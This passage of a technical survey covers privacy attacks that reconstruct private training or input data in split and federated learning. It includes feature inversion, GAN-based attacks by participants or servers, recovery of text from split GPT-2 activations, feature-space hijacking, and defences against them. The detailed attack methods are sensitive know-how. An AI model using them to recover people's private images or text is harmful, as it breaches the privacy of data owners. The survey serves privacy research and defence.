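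The search starts from a uniformly grey picture. Each step computes the picture's features, backpropagates the objective through $f$ to find how each pixel should change, and moves the pixels slightly in that direction. The search ran for 500 steps at early split points and for 5,000 steps, each a tenth of the size, at late ones.

The prior seems to have affected the reconstructions less than one would expect from the formula. *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, a later journal version by He, Zhang and Lee, sets $\lambda$ to zero for every split before the first fully connected layer. It gives the same white-box scores on MNIST digits as the original paper, so those reconstructions apparently came from matching features alone.

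Mahendran and Vedaldi had already used a similar search to invert vision networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), to see what information a network preserves. They also mentioned training a second network as the inverse, but pointed out that many images usually lead to the same features, so there is no single inverse to learn.

### Training the inverse once

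In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to reconstruct images from their features. Its output is a blurry average of all images that fit the features, which they call the "expected pre-image". The blur was useful for their purpose because it showed which details the features do not determine. In a follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), they treated the blur as a defect to remove.

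One of their tests shows how much such a decoder can add from its training data. They computed standard hand-designed features from greyscale photos and trained decoders to output colour. The decoders often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, although the features contained no colour information. They left areas grey where they could not infer the colour, and occasionally produced the wrong one.

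He et al. used this tool in an attack. Their black-box attacker queries the client's part of the network and trains such a decoder, which they call an inverse network, on the resulting input-feature pairs. The decoder's architecture need not resemble the client network's, and in their experiments it was entirely different. For auxiliary data, they tried the images used to train the target model, other images from the same distribution, and random noise.

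A trained decoder is also much faster to use than a search. rMLE solves for the pixels of one picture, so the attacker has to start again from a grey image for each new feature vector. Training a decoder sets the network's weights once, and the attacker can then reuse them for every picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox needed about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for their search.

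*Ginver* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on the same tasks. At the deepest split point, its trained decoder reconstructed 100 CIFAR-10 photos in 0.68 seconds, while He and colleagues' search (rMLE) took 446 seconds. For 100 faces, the times were 1.37 and 992 seconds. These times exclude training the decoder, so the search may still take less time overall for a handful of pictures. He and colleagues' inverse network also needs just one pass, so Yin and colleagues' general criticism that earlier attacks repeat the work on every input applies only to rMLE.

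Ginver's more original contribution is a way to train a decoder $G$ without any images. The attacker collects features from clients and minimises

$$\left\| f(G(z)) - z \right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(G(z)),$$

which compares features with features, as rMLE does, but adjusts the decoder's weights instead of the pixels. The white-box version backpropagates through $f$. The black-box version cannot, so for each reconstruction it queries $f$ with 50 slightly altered copies and estimates from the results which changes bring the features closer. With the last convolutional layers on the client, the white-box decoder's reconstructions had a median SSIM of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on faces, while the black-box version's came out obscure. The attacker in these tests still had thousands of feature vectors from the same image collection as the victims' photos, which is itself a good deal of knowledge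 about the distribution.

### Imitating the client network without queries

A query-free attacker has no pairs to train on. He and colleagues assume that this attacker, as the server, knows its own layers, written $h$ here, and holds labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$ of the same kind as the private data. The attacker trains a shadow model $g$ in place of the client's layers so that the combined network classifies correctly:

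$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{g} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\left(h(g(x_i)),\, y_i\right).$$

The server's layers stay fixed. Once the shadow model works, the attacker runs rMLE with $\hat{f}$ in place of $f$.

This loss only requires features that lead to the right label. Suppose the server's layers use one feature to detect cats, and any positive value means the picture shows a cat. The real client network might output 0.7 for a dark cat and 3.2 for a pale one, while the shadow model outputs 1 for every cat. Both lead to the right label, but an attacker who receives 3.2 cannot learn from the shadow model that the cat was pale. Later attacks therefore add a discriminator to make the shadow model's features resemble the client's.

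### What the three attackers recovered

He and colleagues used two small networks. LeNet-5, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, classified MNIST digits, and a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers classified CIFAR-10 photos. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM. The columns show how many convolutional layers the client kept. "Known structure" means the attacker knew the client network's architecture but not its weights.

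| Attack | MNIST, 1 layer | MNIST, 2 layers | CIFAR-10, 1 layer | CIFAR-10, 4 layers | CIFAR-10, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box rMLE | 39.69 / 1.00 | 15.10 / 0.60 | 37.59 / 1.00 | 19.47 / 0.69 | 13.38 / 0.16 |
| Decoder, original training images | 39.64 / 0.99 | 20.35 / 0.73 | 49.88 / 1.00 | 19.81 / 0.69 | 15.42 / 0.31 |
| Decoder, other images of the same kind | 40.72 / 1.00 | 20.81 / 0.80 | 49.02 / 1.00 | 19.36 / 0.68 | 13.95 / 0.22 |
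| Decoder, random noise | 14.76 / 0.72 | 7.72 / 0.43 | 48.59 / 1.00 | 12.79 / 0.29 | 12.37 / 0.04 |
| Query-free, original images, known structure | 17.60 / 0.74 | 9.61 / 0.50 | 21.16 / 0.91 | 12.74 / 0.18 | 11.09 / 0.04 |
| Query-free, other images, known structure | 21.53 / 0.91 | 9.27 / 0.47 | 21.45 / 0.91 | 11.51 / 0.17 | 11.98 / 0.01 |
| Query-free, original images, unknown structure | 12.59 / 0.64 | 8.05 / 0.38 | 17.55 / 0.63 | 12.46 / 0.27 | 10.68 / 0.02 |
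| Query-free, other images, unknown structure | 17.86 / 0.70 | 8.03 / 0.32 | 13.06 / 0.16 | 11.30 / 0.05 | 11.47 / 0.08 |

The black-box decoder often beat the white-box search, by more than 5 dB on digits when the client kept both convolutional layers. The white-box attacker knows more about the network, but the decoder was trained on thousands of digits. Its training also minimises pixel error, which PSNR measures, while rMLE minimises feature error, which doesn't guarantee low pixel error. A white-box attacker with suitable images can train a decoder too.

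The attacker does not need the original training images, since other images of the same kind worked about as well except at the deepest CIFAR-10 split. Noise worked poorly except when the client kept a single layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where a decoder trained on noise reconstructed photos almost perfectly, at 48.59 dB. That layer is a convolution with no activation function after it, so it is a linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 65,536 features. A linear inverse that works on noise also works on photos. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first MNIST convolution is also linear and noise gave only 14.76 dB there.

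Losing query access weakened the attack much more than losing the weights. With four layers of the CIFAR-10 network on the client, SSIM fell from 0.68 or 0.69 for a decoder trained on real images to between 0.05 and 0.27. When He and colleagues let the attacker train a shadow model on queried pairs and then run rMLE, the attack reached 18.02 dB and an SSIM of 0.69 at the same split, close to the decoder's results. So the shadow model is probably sound in itself, and the main difficulty seems to be learning the client network from labels alone.

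He and colleagues count an image with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable. In the journal version, they treat an image with a PSNR above 10 dB or an SSIM above 0.3 as recognisable. The 10 dB rule does not carry over from digits to photos, because the white-box search with six layers of the CIFAR-10 network on the client reached 13.38 dB, and they describe those pictures as hardly recognisable.

They also moved the split through every layer of LeNet and found that quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer. Such a layer mixes values from the whole picture and usually outputs far fewer numbers than it receives. They recommend that the client keep at least one fully connected layer on its side, but they tested this only with the query-free attack, the weakest of the three. Dosovitskiy and Brox, who had trained decoders on matched pairs for AlexNet, also found a drop, with about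 twice the error at the first fully connected layer as at the last convolutional layer. However, their decoders still recovered colours and the rough positions of objects from the fully connected layers.

### Auditing newer vision models

The plain decoder has since become a routine test for new split systems. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized-TinyLLaVA*, used a plain decoder to audit a model that answers questions about images. The client sends 27 × 27 × 1,280 features per image, or about 933,000 numbers, twice the number of pixel values in the reconstructed picture. They collected 5,000 images with their features and trained the decoder on four-fifths of them, using a single graphics card. Training minimized a combination of pixel errors, LPIPS and another comparison inside a trained network. The decoder's validation loss was lowest on unmodified features and highest on features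 that their compression method had rounded to a few levels. An example picture reconstructed from the compressed features was heavily blurred.

Guo and colleagues report only loss curves and example pictures. Readers can use these to rank the methods, but not to tell how much private content remains. A decoder's failure to reconstruct the inputs is also weak evidence of privacy if its design did not suit the features.

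*Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) shows how large that second problem can be. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The tested models use 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. The network adds a positional embedding to each token, a learned pattern that marks where the patch came from, and its later layers do not depend on the order of the tokens. A client can therefore shuffle the tokens before sending them and still get the right prediction.

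Shuffling the tokens impaired a standard convolutional decoder, which arranges them in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid into a picture. On ImageNet photos, the decoder's average SSIM over all split points of the ViT-B/16 model fell from 0.700 to 0.246. But the tokens still carried traces of their positional embeddings. A linear classifier predicted the original positions of tokens from the early layers almost perfectly, and a small transformer remained accurate for later layers.

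Leggio and colleagues built an attack called SARA that reconstructs images from shuffled tokens. A position predictor first puts each token back in its most likely place. If two tokens land in the same place, SARA keeps the one with the more confident prediction. A second network, trained on features with random gaps, fills any empty places, and then the plain decoder produces the image. They trained all three parts on a random quarter of the ImageNet training set, separately for every split point. SARA's reconstructions from shuffled tokens were nearly as good as the plain decoder's from unshuffled ones.

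Removing tokens gave better protection because it discards information rather than rearranging it. Clients do this to save computation, either dropping tokens at random or merging similar ones after each block of layers. Leggio and colleagues chose how many tokens to remove using a score that balances accuracy against privacy. After four blocks, random dropping at the chosen rate left 36 of the 196 patch tokens. This substantially degraded reconstructions from ViT-B/16 at late split points. But for MAE-B/16, which has the same architecture and was trained to fill in hidden patches, the SSIM of SARA's reconstructions stayed above 0.5 at every depth. Training a model to reconstruct images seems to make inputs easier to recover from its features.

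They also tested a defence that removes the positional embeddings from the client's layers and retrains those layers until the server's predictions match the original model's. When the defended client also shuffled its tokens, SARA, retrained against it, reached an SSIM of 0.36 to 0.39 on ViT-B/16 at the four split points they list, where the model's accuracy was 78% to 81%. That is far below the 0.700 for unprotected tokens but above the 0.246 that the plain decoder got from shuffled ones. An audit using only the plain decoder would therefore have rated simple shuffling as safer than this better defence.

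### Text that an attacker can check

An attacker can check guesses more reliably for text than for images, because a language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 words and word fragments for GPT-2). An attacker who has the client's layers can run a guessed token through them and compare the result with the received features, usually called activations for text. The right token reproduces the activation, apart from rounding, and a wrong one generally misses it by a clear margin. With images, a slightly wrong pixel can produce slightly wrong features, so a search can settle on an image that almost fits.

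Each activation in GPT-2 also depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. The attacker can therefore recover the first token, then the second given the first, and so on. With 50,000 candidates per position, recovering 32 tokens takes at most 1.6 million guesses, whereas guessing the whole passage at once would mean searching through $50{,}000^{32}$ texts.

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, a framework for privacy tests of split language models, use a learned map to narrow the candidates further. Their attack has three steps:

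1. The attacker runs 32 public passages through its copy of the client's layers. From the resulting pairs it fits a linear map from activations to token embeddings, the vectors by which the model represents its vocabulary. The fit is a ridge regression, which minimises squared error with a penalty on large weights.
2. For each position in the private text, the attacker applies the map to the received activation and lists the 32 tokens whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as the result.
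3. A beam search then reads from left to right, always keeping two partial texts. It extends both with every candidate, recomputes the activations, and keeps the two versions closest to those received.

The map is a very simple decoder fitted to about a thousand tokens, and its list only has to include the right answer. The beam search keeps a second partial text in case the highest-ranked one is wrong.

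Politis and Pappas fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 with different random seeds and attacked each on the same 256 passages of 32 tokens from Wikipedia. The attacker had either the public or the fine-tuned version of the client's layers. They also tested an attacker who sees the gradients the server returns during training. Because the model learns to predict the next token, the gradient at each position points towards that token, and this attacker uses the gradient to choose half of the 32 candidates.

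| Client keeps | Attacker's copy of the layers | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, activations only | Whole passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| 3 layers | fine-tuned | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| 6 layers | public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| 6 layers | fine-tuned | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

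A passage counts as recovered only if all 32 tokens are right. If token errors were independent, a token accuracy of 94.2% would recover $0.942^{32} \approx 15\%$ of passages, close to the 13.71% Politis and Pappas observed. This is why adding gradients nearly tripled the number of complete passages in that setting while raising token accuracy by only three points. When they substituted gradients from other passages, token accuracy fell to 93.91%, slightly below the result without gradients, so the improvement came from the information in the gradients.

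The check is less conclusive when the attacker has only the public layers, because fine-tuning has changed the client's copy. Even the right token then produces an activation slightly different from the one received, so the attacker has to choose the nearest candidate instead of looking for an exact match.

It isn't clear how much of the success comes from checking. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, the linear map without beam search recovered 63% of tokens with six layers on the client. But a small recurrent network, trained as a decoder on more public text, reached 91.67% without any checking on the 256 passages used in the table. A better decoder evidently closes most of the gap, though refining this network's guesses against the received gradients and activations still raised its accuracy to 93.21% with the public layers and 98.25% with the fine-tuned ones.

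Recovery also depends on the kind of text. The linear map recovered 65% of the tokens in program code and every token in synthetic clinical notes. Those notes came from templates, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the map would work on real medical records. Always guessing the most common token would have been right 20% of the time on code and 6% on the notes, compared with 3% on Wikipedia.

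Politis and Pappas also tested clients that try to disguise their activations. When the client compressed each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, an attacker who knew the compressor still recovered 19% to 69% of tokens on average, depending on the split point. In another defence, the client blends each activation with one from an earlier batch and keeps the choice secret. This cut the share of passages recovered in full to at most 1.48%, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and about half to two-thirds of the personal and other names.

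## A participant who uses the shared classifier as a discriminator

An attacker has to receive the victim's features to use a decoder, but an ordinary participant in collaborative training receives only the latest version of the shared model from the others. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Briland Hitaj, Giuseppe Ateniese and Fernando Perez-Cruz showed that the shared model can be enough to produce pictures of the kind of data the others hold. The attacker trains a generator with the shared model as the discriminator, while the other participants keep improving that model.

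They attacked a system that Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov proposed in 2015, in which participants take turns. Each one downloads some or all of the current weights from a central server, trains on local data and uploads some or all of the resulting changes. The participants agree beforehand on the network and the list of labels, so an attacker knows which labels exist even without examples of them.

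### Why a classifier can do the discriminator's job

A discriminator normally learns from real images, and the attacker has none of the class they are after. The victim does have them, and trains the shared classifier on them in every round. Let $p_w(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier, with weights $w$, gives to label $a$ for an image $x$. The attacker downloads $w$, freezes it and trains a generator $G$ on

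$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_u\left[\log p_w(a \mid G(u))\right].$$

The classifier's gradients steer the generator just as a discriminator's would, and they become a better guide as the classifier improves.

On its own, this can go wrong in a familiar way. A classifier that has only learned to tell 3s from other digits may give a high score to a smudge. A real discriminator would learn to reject the smudge, because its training includes generated images as well as real ones. The attacker supplies this missing half by declaring an extra label $c$, which has no real examples, and training the classifier to give that label to generated images. Between them, the victim and the attacker now train the classifier to maximise

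$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in a}\left[\log p_w(a \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_u\left[\log p_w(c \mid G(u))\right],$$

where the victim contributes the left-hand term and the attacker the right-hand one. If $a$ and $c$ were the only labels, $p_w(c \mid x)$ would equal $1 - p_w(a \mid x)$, and this would be exactly the discriminator's objective in an ordinary GAN.

### One round of the attack

Suppose the victim holds 3s and 1s, and the attacker holds only 1s and wants to see the 3s. Once the shared model has reached a set accuracy, each round goes as follows:

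1. The victim downloads the weights, trains on 3s and 1s, and uploads the changes.
2. The attacker downloads the new weights, makes a copy to serve as the discriminator, and trains the generator to produce images that the copy labels as 3s.
3. The attacker generates a batch of these images, labels them $c$ and mixes them with the real 1s.
4. The attacker trains the local model on this mixture and uploads the changes.

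The shared classifier now tends to misclassify real 3s as $c$. When the victim next trains, gradient descent corrects this by adjusting the weights to pick up whatever distinguishes real 3s from the generated ones. If the generated strokes are too straight, for example, the classifier becomes more sensitive to curvature. The victim uploads this change, and the attacker's generator can learn from it. To the victim, this looks like ordinary training on two classes that are hard to tell apart.

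Hitaj and colleagues ran the attack on 0s and 3s, with and without the false label. The digits were much crisper with the false label after 50 passes of training per participant. The generator began to produce good images once the shared model was about 80% accurate.

### Digits and faces

In the main MNIST experiment, the victim held the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker held 5 to 9 plus the false label. The generator produced recognisable versions of the victim's digits, even when participants uploaded and downloaded only 10% of the parameters each time.

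The evidence is a set of pictures showing each generated digit next to the closest image in the victim's training data. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so almost any well-drawn 3 will closely match one of them. The pictures therefore show that the generator learned to draw 3s, but not that it copied a particular one.

The face experiments used the AT&T dataset, which has ten greyscale photos of each of 40 people. In the largest experiment, 40 honest participants each held the photos of one person, and a 41st, the attacker, had no data and trained only on generated images. When participants shared all their parameters, the generator produced a face that clearly resembled the targeted person. Hitaj and colleagues report that the attack still gave very good results with differential privacy switched on. In their two-participant face tests, the images were noisier, especially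 when participants uploaded few parameters and the classifier stayed inaccurate.

These pictures are generated images, not stored records. The paper describes them as prototypical samples of a class and says that the generated face was not in the training set. Such samples can still reveal something new. For example, a generator aimed at the horse class of CIFAR-10 produced images of horse-like animals, so giving the class a meaningless name such as "jj3h221f" would not have hidden what it contained.

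### How much the noise protected

Shokri and Shmatikov had proposed adding noise to the uploads to provide differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect what anyone else sees. For any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs, a noisy procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(X') \in S].$$

A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. Hitaj and colleagues tried budgets of 100 and 10 for each uploaded parameter, and the attack still worked. At a budget of 0.01 the attack failed, but the shared model also learned nothing. They concluded that the generator succeeds whenever the model is learning.

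These budgets are so large that the experiment shows little about differential privacy. *Deep learning and differential privacy notes* (2019) quotes an example from Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. Someone with a secret 64-bit number draws two random 64-bit numbers, publishes their common value if they match, and otherwise publishes the secret. The secret stays hidden about once in $2^{64}$ attempts, yet this procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon \approx 88.7$. A budget of 100 for a single parameter therefore guarantees practically nothing, and the budgets add up over all the uploaded parameters and rounds.

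Later experiments also contradict the conclusion that the attack works whenever the model learns. *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (Huang, Lei and Xiang, 2023) repeated the attack on MNIST with federated averaging. With enough noise, the generated digits became unrecognisable while the shared model still reached 91.65% accuracy, compared with about 99.2% without noise. Limiting the size of each update also stopped the attack, and the model reached 97% accuracy. Uploading only some of the parameters did not stop the attack, even when clients left out 90% of them.

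### One record or one person

Hitaj and colleagues say that their attack does not violate differential privacy. The guarantee concerns whether one particular photo was in the training data. The attack produces a different photo of the same person, and it would work just as well if the victim had left out any one of their ten photos.

Hitaj and colleagues reply that the guarantee applies to the wrong unit. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains that a "record" can be a single training example or everything that one individual contributes. A record-level budget of 1 allows one photo to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$. For ten photos together, the budget grows to 10 and the factor to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. User-level privacy applies the original limit to all ten together. They accept that user-level privacy would protect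 against their attack, but did not know how to build a practical system with it.

In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Luca Melis and colleagues used user-level privacy to train a gender classifier on photos of faces. The classifier failed to converge with any number of participants up to 30. The noise needed to hide one participant is too large when there are few others, and Melis and colleagues think the method needs at least thousands of participants.

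Adding participants would not solve the problem for the 41-participant face recogniser. User-level privacy requires the model to be nearly the same whether or not a given person takes part. But if only one phone has a person's photos, a model that has learned to recognise that person must differ from one trained without that phone. Under a strict privacy budget, the model cannot learn that class. User-level privacy suits classes that many people share, such as handwritten digits, where generated images reveal much less about any one person.

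### Whether collaborative learning is "fundamentally broken"

*Deep Models Under the GAN* calls distributed, federated and decentralised deep learning "fundamentally broken" in its abstract. Melis and colleagues object that an attacker breaches privacy only by learning more about the training inputs than about other members of the same class, and they know of no evidence that the generator can distinguish the two. When they ran the attack on a gender classifier, it produced a generic female face, from which nobody could tell whether any particular woman's photo was in the training data. McSherry similarly argues that if learning what a class looks like counted as an attack on the people in it, all of statistics would be broken too.

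Shmatikov (2017) also questioned, in lecture slides, whether such inferences breach privacy. Shmatikov had a stake in the answer, having helped design the system under attack and being one of Melis's co-authors. Still, the objection seems right for most classifiers. "Fundamentally broken" is too strong for collaborative learning in general, but it fits a shared face recogniser in which each class is one person, because the typical member of the class is then the victim.

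Hitaj and colleagues' claim about who can attack is better supported. In centralised training, only the service provider can misuse the data, whereas in collaborative training any participant can try. Secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, does not prevent this because the attacker needs only the combined model, which every participant receives.

### Averaging many clients

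They also expected the attack to work equally well in federated learning, but did not test it there. Averaging should make the attack harder, because the server mixes the attacker's update with everyone else's. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on the AT&T faces with 20 federated clients, and the generator did not converge.

Huang and colleagues had more success with MNIST. The table gives the number of communication rounds the attack needed to produce recognisable digits, by number of clients and the share that took part in each round.

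| Share taking part | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 77 | 393 | failed |
| Half | 50 | 89 | 120 | failed |
| 30% | 95 | 72 | 110 | 198 |
| 10% | 149 | 211 | 188 | 320 |

Having more clients per round gives the attacker more turns but reduces each turn's influence on the average. The attack stopped working at around 100 clients per round.

Huang and colleagues' results show that the generator also works when nine other clients each hold a share of the target digit. It therefore does not need one participant to own the whole target class, although critics of the attack, including the survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020), say the attack assumes this. Sole ownership still matters for interpreting the result, because a 3 learned from nine clients cannot be attributed to any one of them.

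The type of image also matters. On CIFAR-10, where two pictures of a car may have little in common, the attack did poorly even with only two clients. Huang and colleagues obtained recognisable faces, again with two clients. Only one of these federated tests, by Wang and colleagues, combined faces with more than two clients. The attack failed in that test, which had 20 clients and used it as a baseline for their own attack.

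### A server that targets one client

The mGAN-AI attack moves the attacker to the server, which receives each client's update separately. The aim is to recover what distinguishes one client's data from other data in the same class. The discriminator shares its layers with the shared model but has three outputs, which estimate whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it came from the victim or another client. The generator takes a random vector, a class and an identity as input.

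In each round, the server starts the discriminator from the shared model plus the victim's update. It then trains the two networks on

$$\min_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}, \qquad \min_G \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cat}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{id}},$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss for one output. (The paper prints $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}$ with the opposite sign, which would train the discriminator to be wrong.) The generator does well when the discriminator takes its images for real, puts them in the requested class and attributes them to the victim.

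The server does not have the examples this training needs. For real images in general, it uses auxiliary data, such as the test set a server would keep to check the shared model. To represent each client, it searches for synthetic images that would have produced that client's update. Other attacks use this method to recover individual training images.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack by giving the victim's data a conspicuous property. On MNIST, with ten clients, they rotated the victim's digits, and the generated digits were rotated too. In the face test, the victim held photos of two people wearing glasses, and other clients held photos of the same two people without them. The generator reproduced both people with glasses, while its images of everyone else were badly distorted. This goes beyond the 2017 attack, since the class alone could not have determined whether the glasses would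 appear. But the result still shows only a pattern in the victim's data, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that the server can recover "the actual training samples".

The attack described above is passive. In the active form, the server sends the victim a separate copy of the model that no other client trains. The discriminator then learns from the victim's data alone and no longer needs the identity output. Wang and colleagues compared the attacks using the Inception Score, which is higher when a standard classifier assigns each image to one class with high probability and the set of images covers many classes.

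| Images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Real photos | 1.55 |
| Active mGAN-AI | 1.61 |
| Passive mGAN-AI | 1.42 |
| Hitaj and colleagues' attack | 1.18 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 |

The active attack scored higher than the real photos, which shows that this score is a poor measure of accuracy. It doesn't compare the generated face with the victim's. The glasses are better evidence, but they were judged by eye on a handful of images.

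Secure aggregation would block mGAN-AI, because the server could no longer read the victim's update. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that secure aggregation would also prevent the server from checking updates for sabotage.

### Hiding the class score

*Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday, 2019) defends against this attack by making class scores depend on secret keys. Each participant draws a secret random vector $\psi_c$, called a class key, for each of its classes. The shared network outputs a unit vector $\phi(x)$ for each image $x$ instead of class probabilities, and the score for class $c$ is the dot product $\langle \phi(x), \psi_c \rangle$. Participants train the network to make this score high for their own images of class $c$. An attacker without the key cannot calculate the score, and so cannot use it to train a generator.

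The attacker can still guess a key, but a random guess will almost always be about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ away from the real one, because two random vectors of length 1 with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. On MNIST, the generated digits were unrecognisable when the guess was only 0.5 away from the real key. For faces, the distance had to be about 1.1, which leaves a narrower margin. With random keys of about 16,000 entries, a classifier trained on real digits recognised none of the generated ones. With only 128 entries, the generated faces still seemed to resemble someone in the data. When Sariyildiz and colleagues gave the attacker the real key, the attack worked as well as it had without any defence.

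That last result matters because participants have to publish their keys after training if they want others to use the classifier. An attacker who saved the weights from each round could then train a generator against them. The attacker could no longer influence the victim with the false label, but would have access to the class scores again. The keys give lasting protection only if participants never publish them and use the network just to produce representations for their own purposes.

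### Reducing the attacker's influence

Huang and colleagues instead changed how the server combines the clients' models. In their method, Fed-EDKD, the server keeps the $K$ models separate and averages their outputs:

$$M_T(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M^k(x).$$

It then trains a single smaller model to imitate this average and sends that model to the clients. The server has no real images for this step, so it trains its own generator to produce suitable inputs. Here the attacker controls only one of the $K$ models that contribute to the output, whereas in ordinary averaging they can directly influence every weight of the shared model.

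The digits generated by the attack became heavily blurred, and the faces lost almost all their features. SSIM on the digits fell from 0.49 to 0.04, but the images are more meaningful than this score because a class representative has no single original to compare against. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.2% to 98.5% when the clients had similar data, and from 97.9% to 94.7% when each held only two kinds of digit. The clients did no extra work, but the server needed about 65 seconds per round instead of a thousandth of a second.

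Fed-EDKD also requires the server to read each client's model individually, so clients cannot combine it with ordinary secure aggregation. It protects clients from one another by giving the server the same access that mGAN-AI exploits.

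## A server that steers the client's network

An attacker who joins collaborative training as a participant can influence the others only through the shared model. In split learning, the server has more direct control, because the client updates its layers with whatever gradient the server returns. Pasquini and colleagues exploited this in the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), which trains the client network to imitate a network that the attacker can already invert. By contrast, the query-free attack by He and colleagues trains a shadow model to imitate the client network.

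### Three networks and three losses

The server needs public images of the same kind as the private ones, but no labels. It does not need to know the client network's architecture or weights, or even the task. It discards its own layers and trains three other networks. A pilot encoder $\tilde{f}$ turns an image into a code of the same size as the client's features, and a decoder $\tilde{f}^{-1}$ turns the code back into an image. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a code came from the pilot rather than the client.

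In each round, the client sends the features $f(x_{\text{priv}})$ of a private batch as usual. The server draws a public batch $x_{\text{pub}}$ and does three things:

1. It updates the pilot and the decoder together to reduce their reconstruction error on the public images,
$$\mathcal{L}_{\tilde{f},\tilde{f}^{-1}} = \left\| \tilde{f}^{-1}(\tilde{f}(x_{\text{pub}})) - x_{\text{pub}} \right\|^2 .$$
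2. It updates the discriminator to reduce
$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log\left(1 - D(\tilde{f}(x_{\text{pub}}))\right) + \log D(f(x_{\text{priv}})),$$
which falls as $D$ scores the pilot's codes closer to 1 and the client's features closer to 0.
3. It computes a loss for the client,
$$\mathcal{L}_f = \log\left(1 - D(f(x_{\text{priv}}))\right),$$
which falls as $D$ mistakes the client's features for the pilot's codes. It sends the client the gradient of this loss with respect to the features.

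That false gradient contains one number per feature, like the task gradient the client expects, so the client backpropagates it through $f$ and updates its weights. Over many rounds, the client's features come to resemble the pilot's codes. The server can then reconstruct each private image as $\tilde{f}^{-1}(f(x_{\text{priv}}))$.

In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues used a Wasserstein loss, in which $D$ outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. This made training faster and more stable.

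The attack is still possible in U-shaped split learning. The server can send made-up inputs to the client's final layers, ignore the gradient they return, and send the discriminator's gradient to the first layers as before. Clients also rely on the server to report the model's performance, so the server can prolong training until the reconstructions are good enough. Since each client sends its features separately, the server can match each reconstructed image to its client.

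### Why inputs land near their own codes

The discriminator compares two collections of codes. It cannot check whether the client gives a particular image the same code as the pilot would, because the server does not have the private image.

Suppose every picture is either all black or all white, with equal chance, and the pilot encodes black as −1 and white as +1. A client network that does the same will fool the discriminator, but so will one that encodes black as +1 and white as −1, because half the features are still −1 and half are +1. With the second network, the decoder returns the negative of every picture. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training promotes "a topological matching between feature spaces rather than a functional equivalence between networks".

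Real image collections allow fewer such swaps. If 70% of the pictures were white, the swapped network would produce too many −1s and the discriminator would detect it. A collection of faces has many more such regularities, and a swap would have to preserve all of them. Some swaps could do so in principle. For example, mirrored faces look about as realistic as the originals. But both the pilot and the client network are convolutional, so each feature depends mainly on one region of the image, and such a network cannot easily move the left side of a face to the right.

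Pasquini and colleagues also kept the pilot very simple to give the client an easy target. For the deepest split, they list four convolutions with no nonlinear activation, which together form a linear map. They made the discriminator deeper than the other networks so that it would detect small differences between the two collections.

Later measurements support the idea that architecture matters. In *URVFL*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a related attack on CIFAR-10 photos with different attacker encoders. The reconstruction error was 0.030 when the encoder had the same convolutional design as the client network, and 0.255 when it used fully connected layers, which have no built-in link between a code's position and an image region.

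Under FSHA, each input's features mostly landed near the code that the attacker's own encoder would have produced for that input, but less closely when the images were more varied. The average cosine distance between the two, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones, was 0.09 on MNIST, 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 200 kinds of everyday image.

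### What the server recovered

Pasquini and colleagues attacked a residual network at four split points on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Omniglot (1,623 kinds of handwritten character) and CelebA. FSHA needed about 1,000 rounds to reconstruct the digits and clothing accurately, 2,000 for Omniglot and 3,000 for the faces. In the randomly chosen examples they showed, the reconstructions closely matched the originals.

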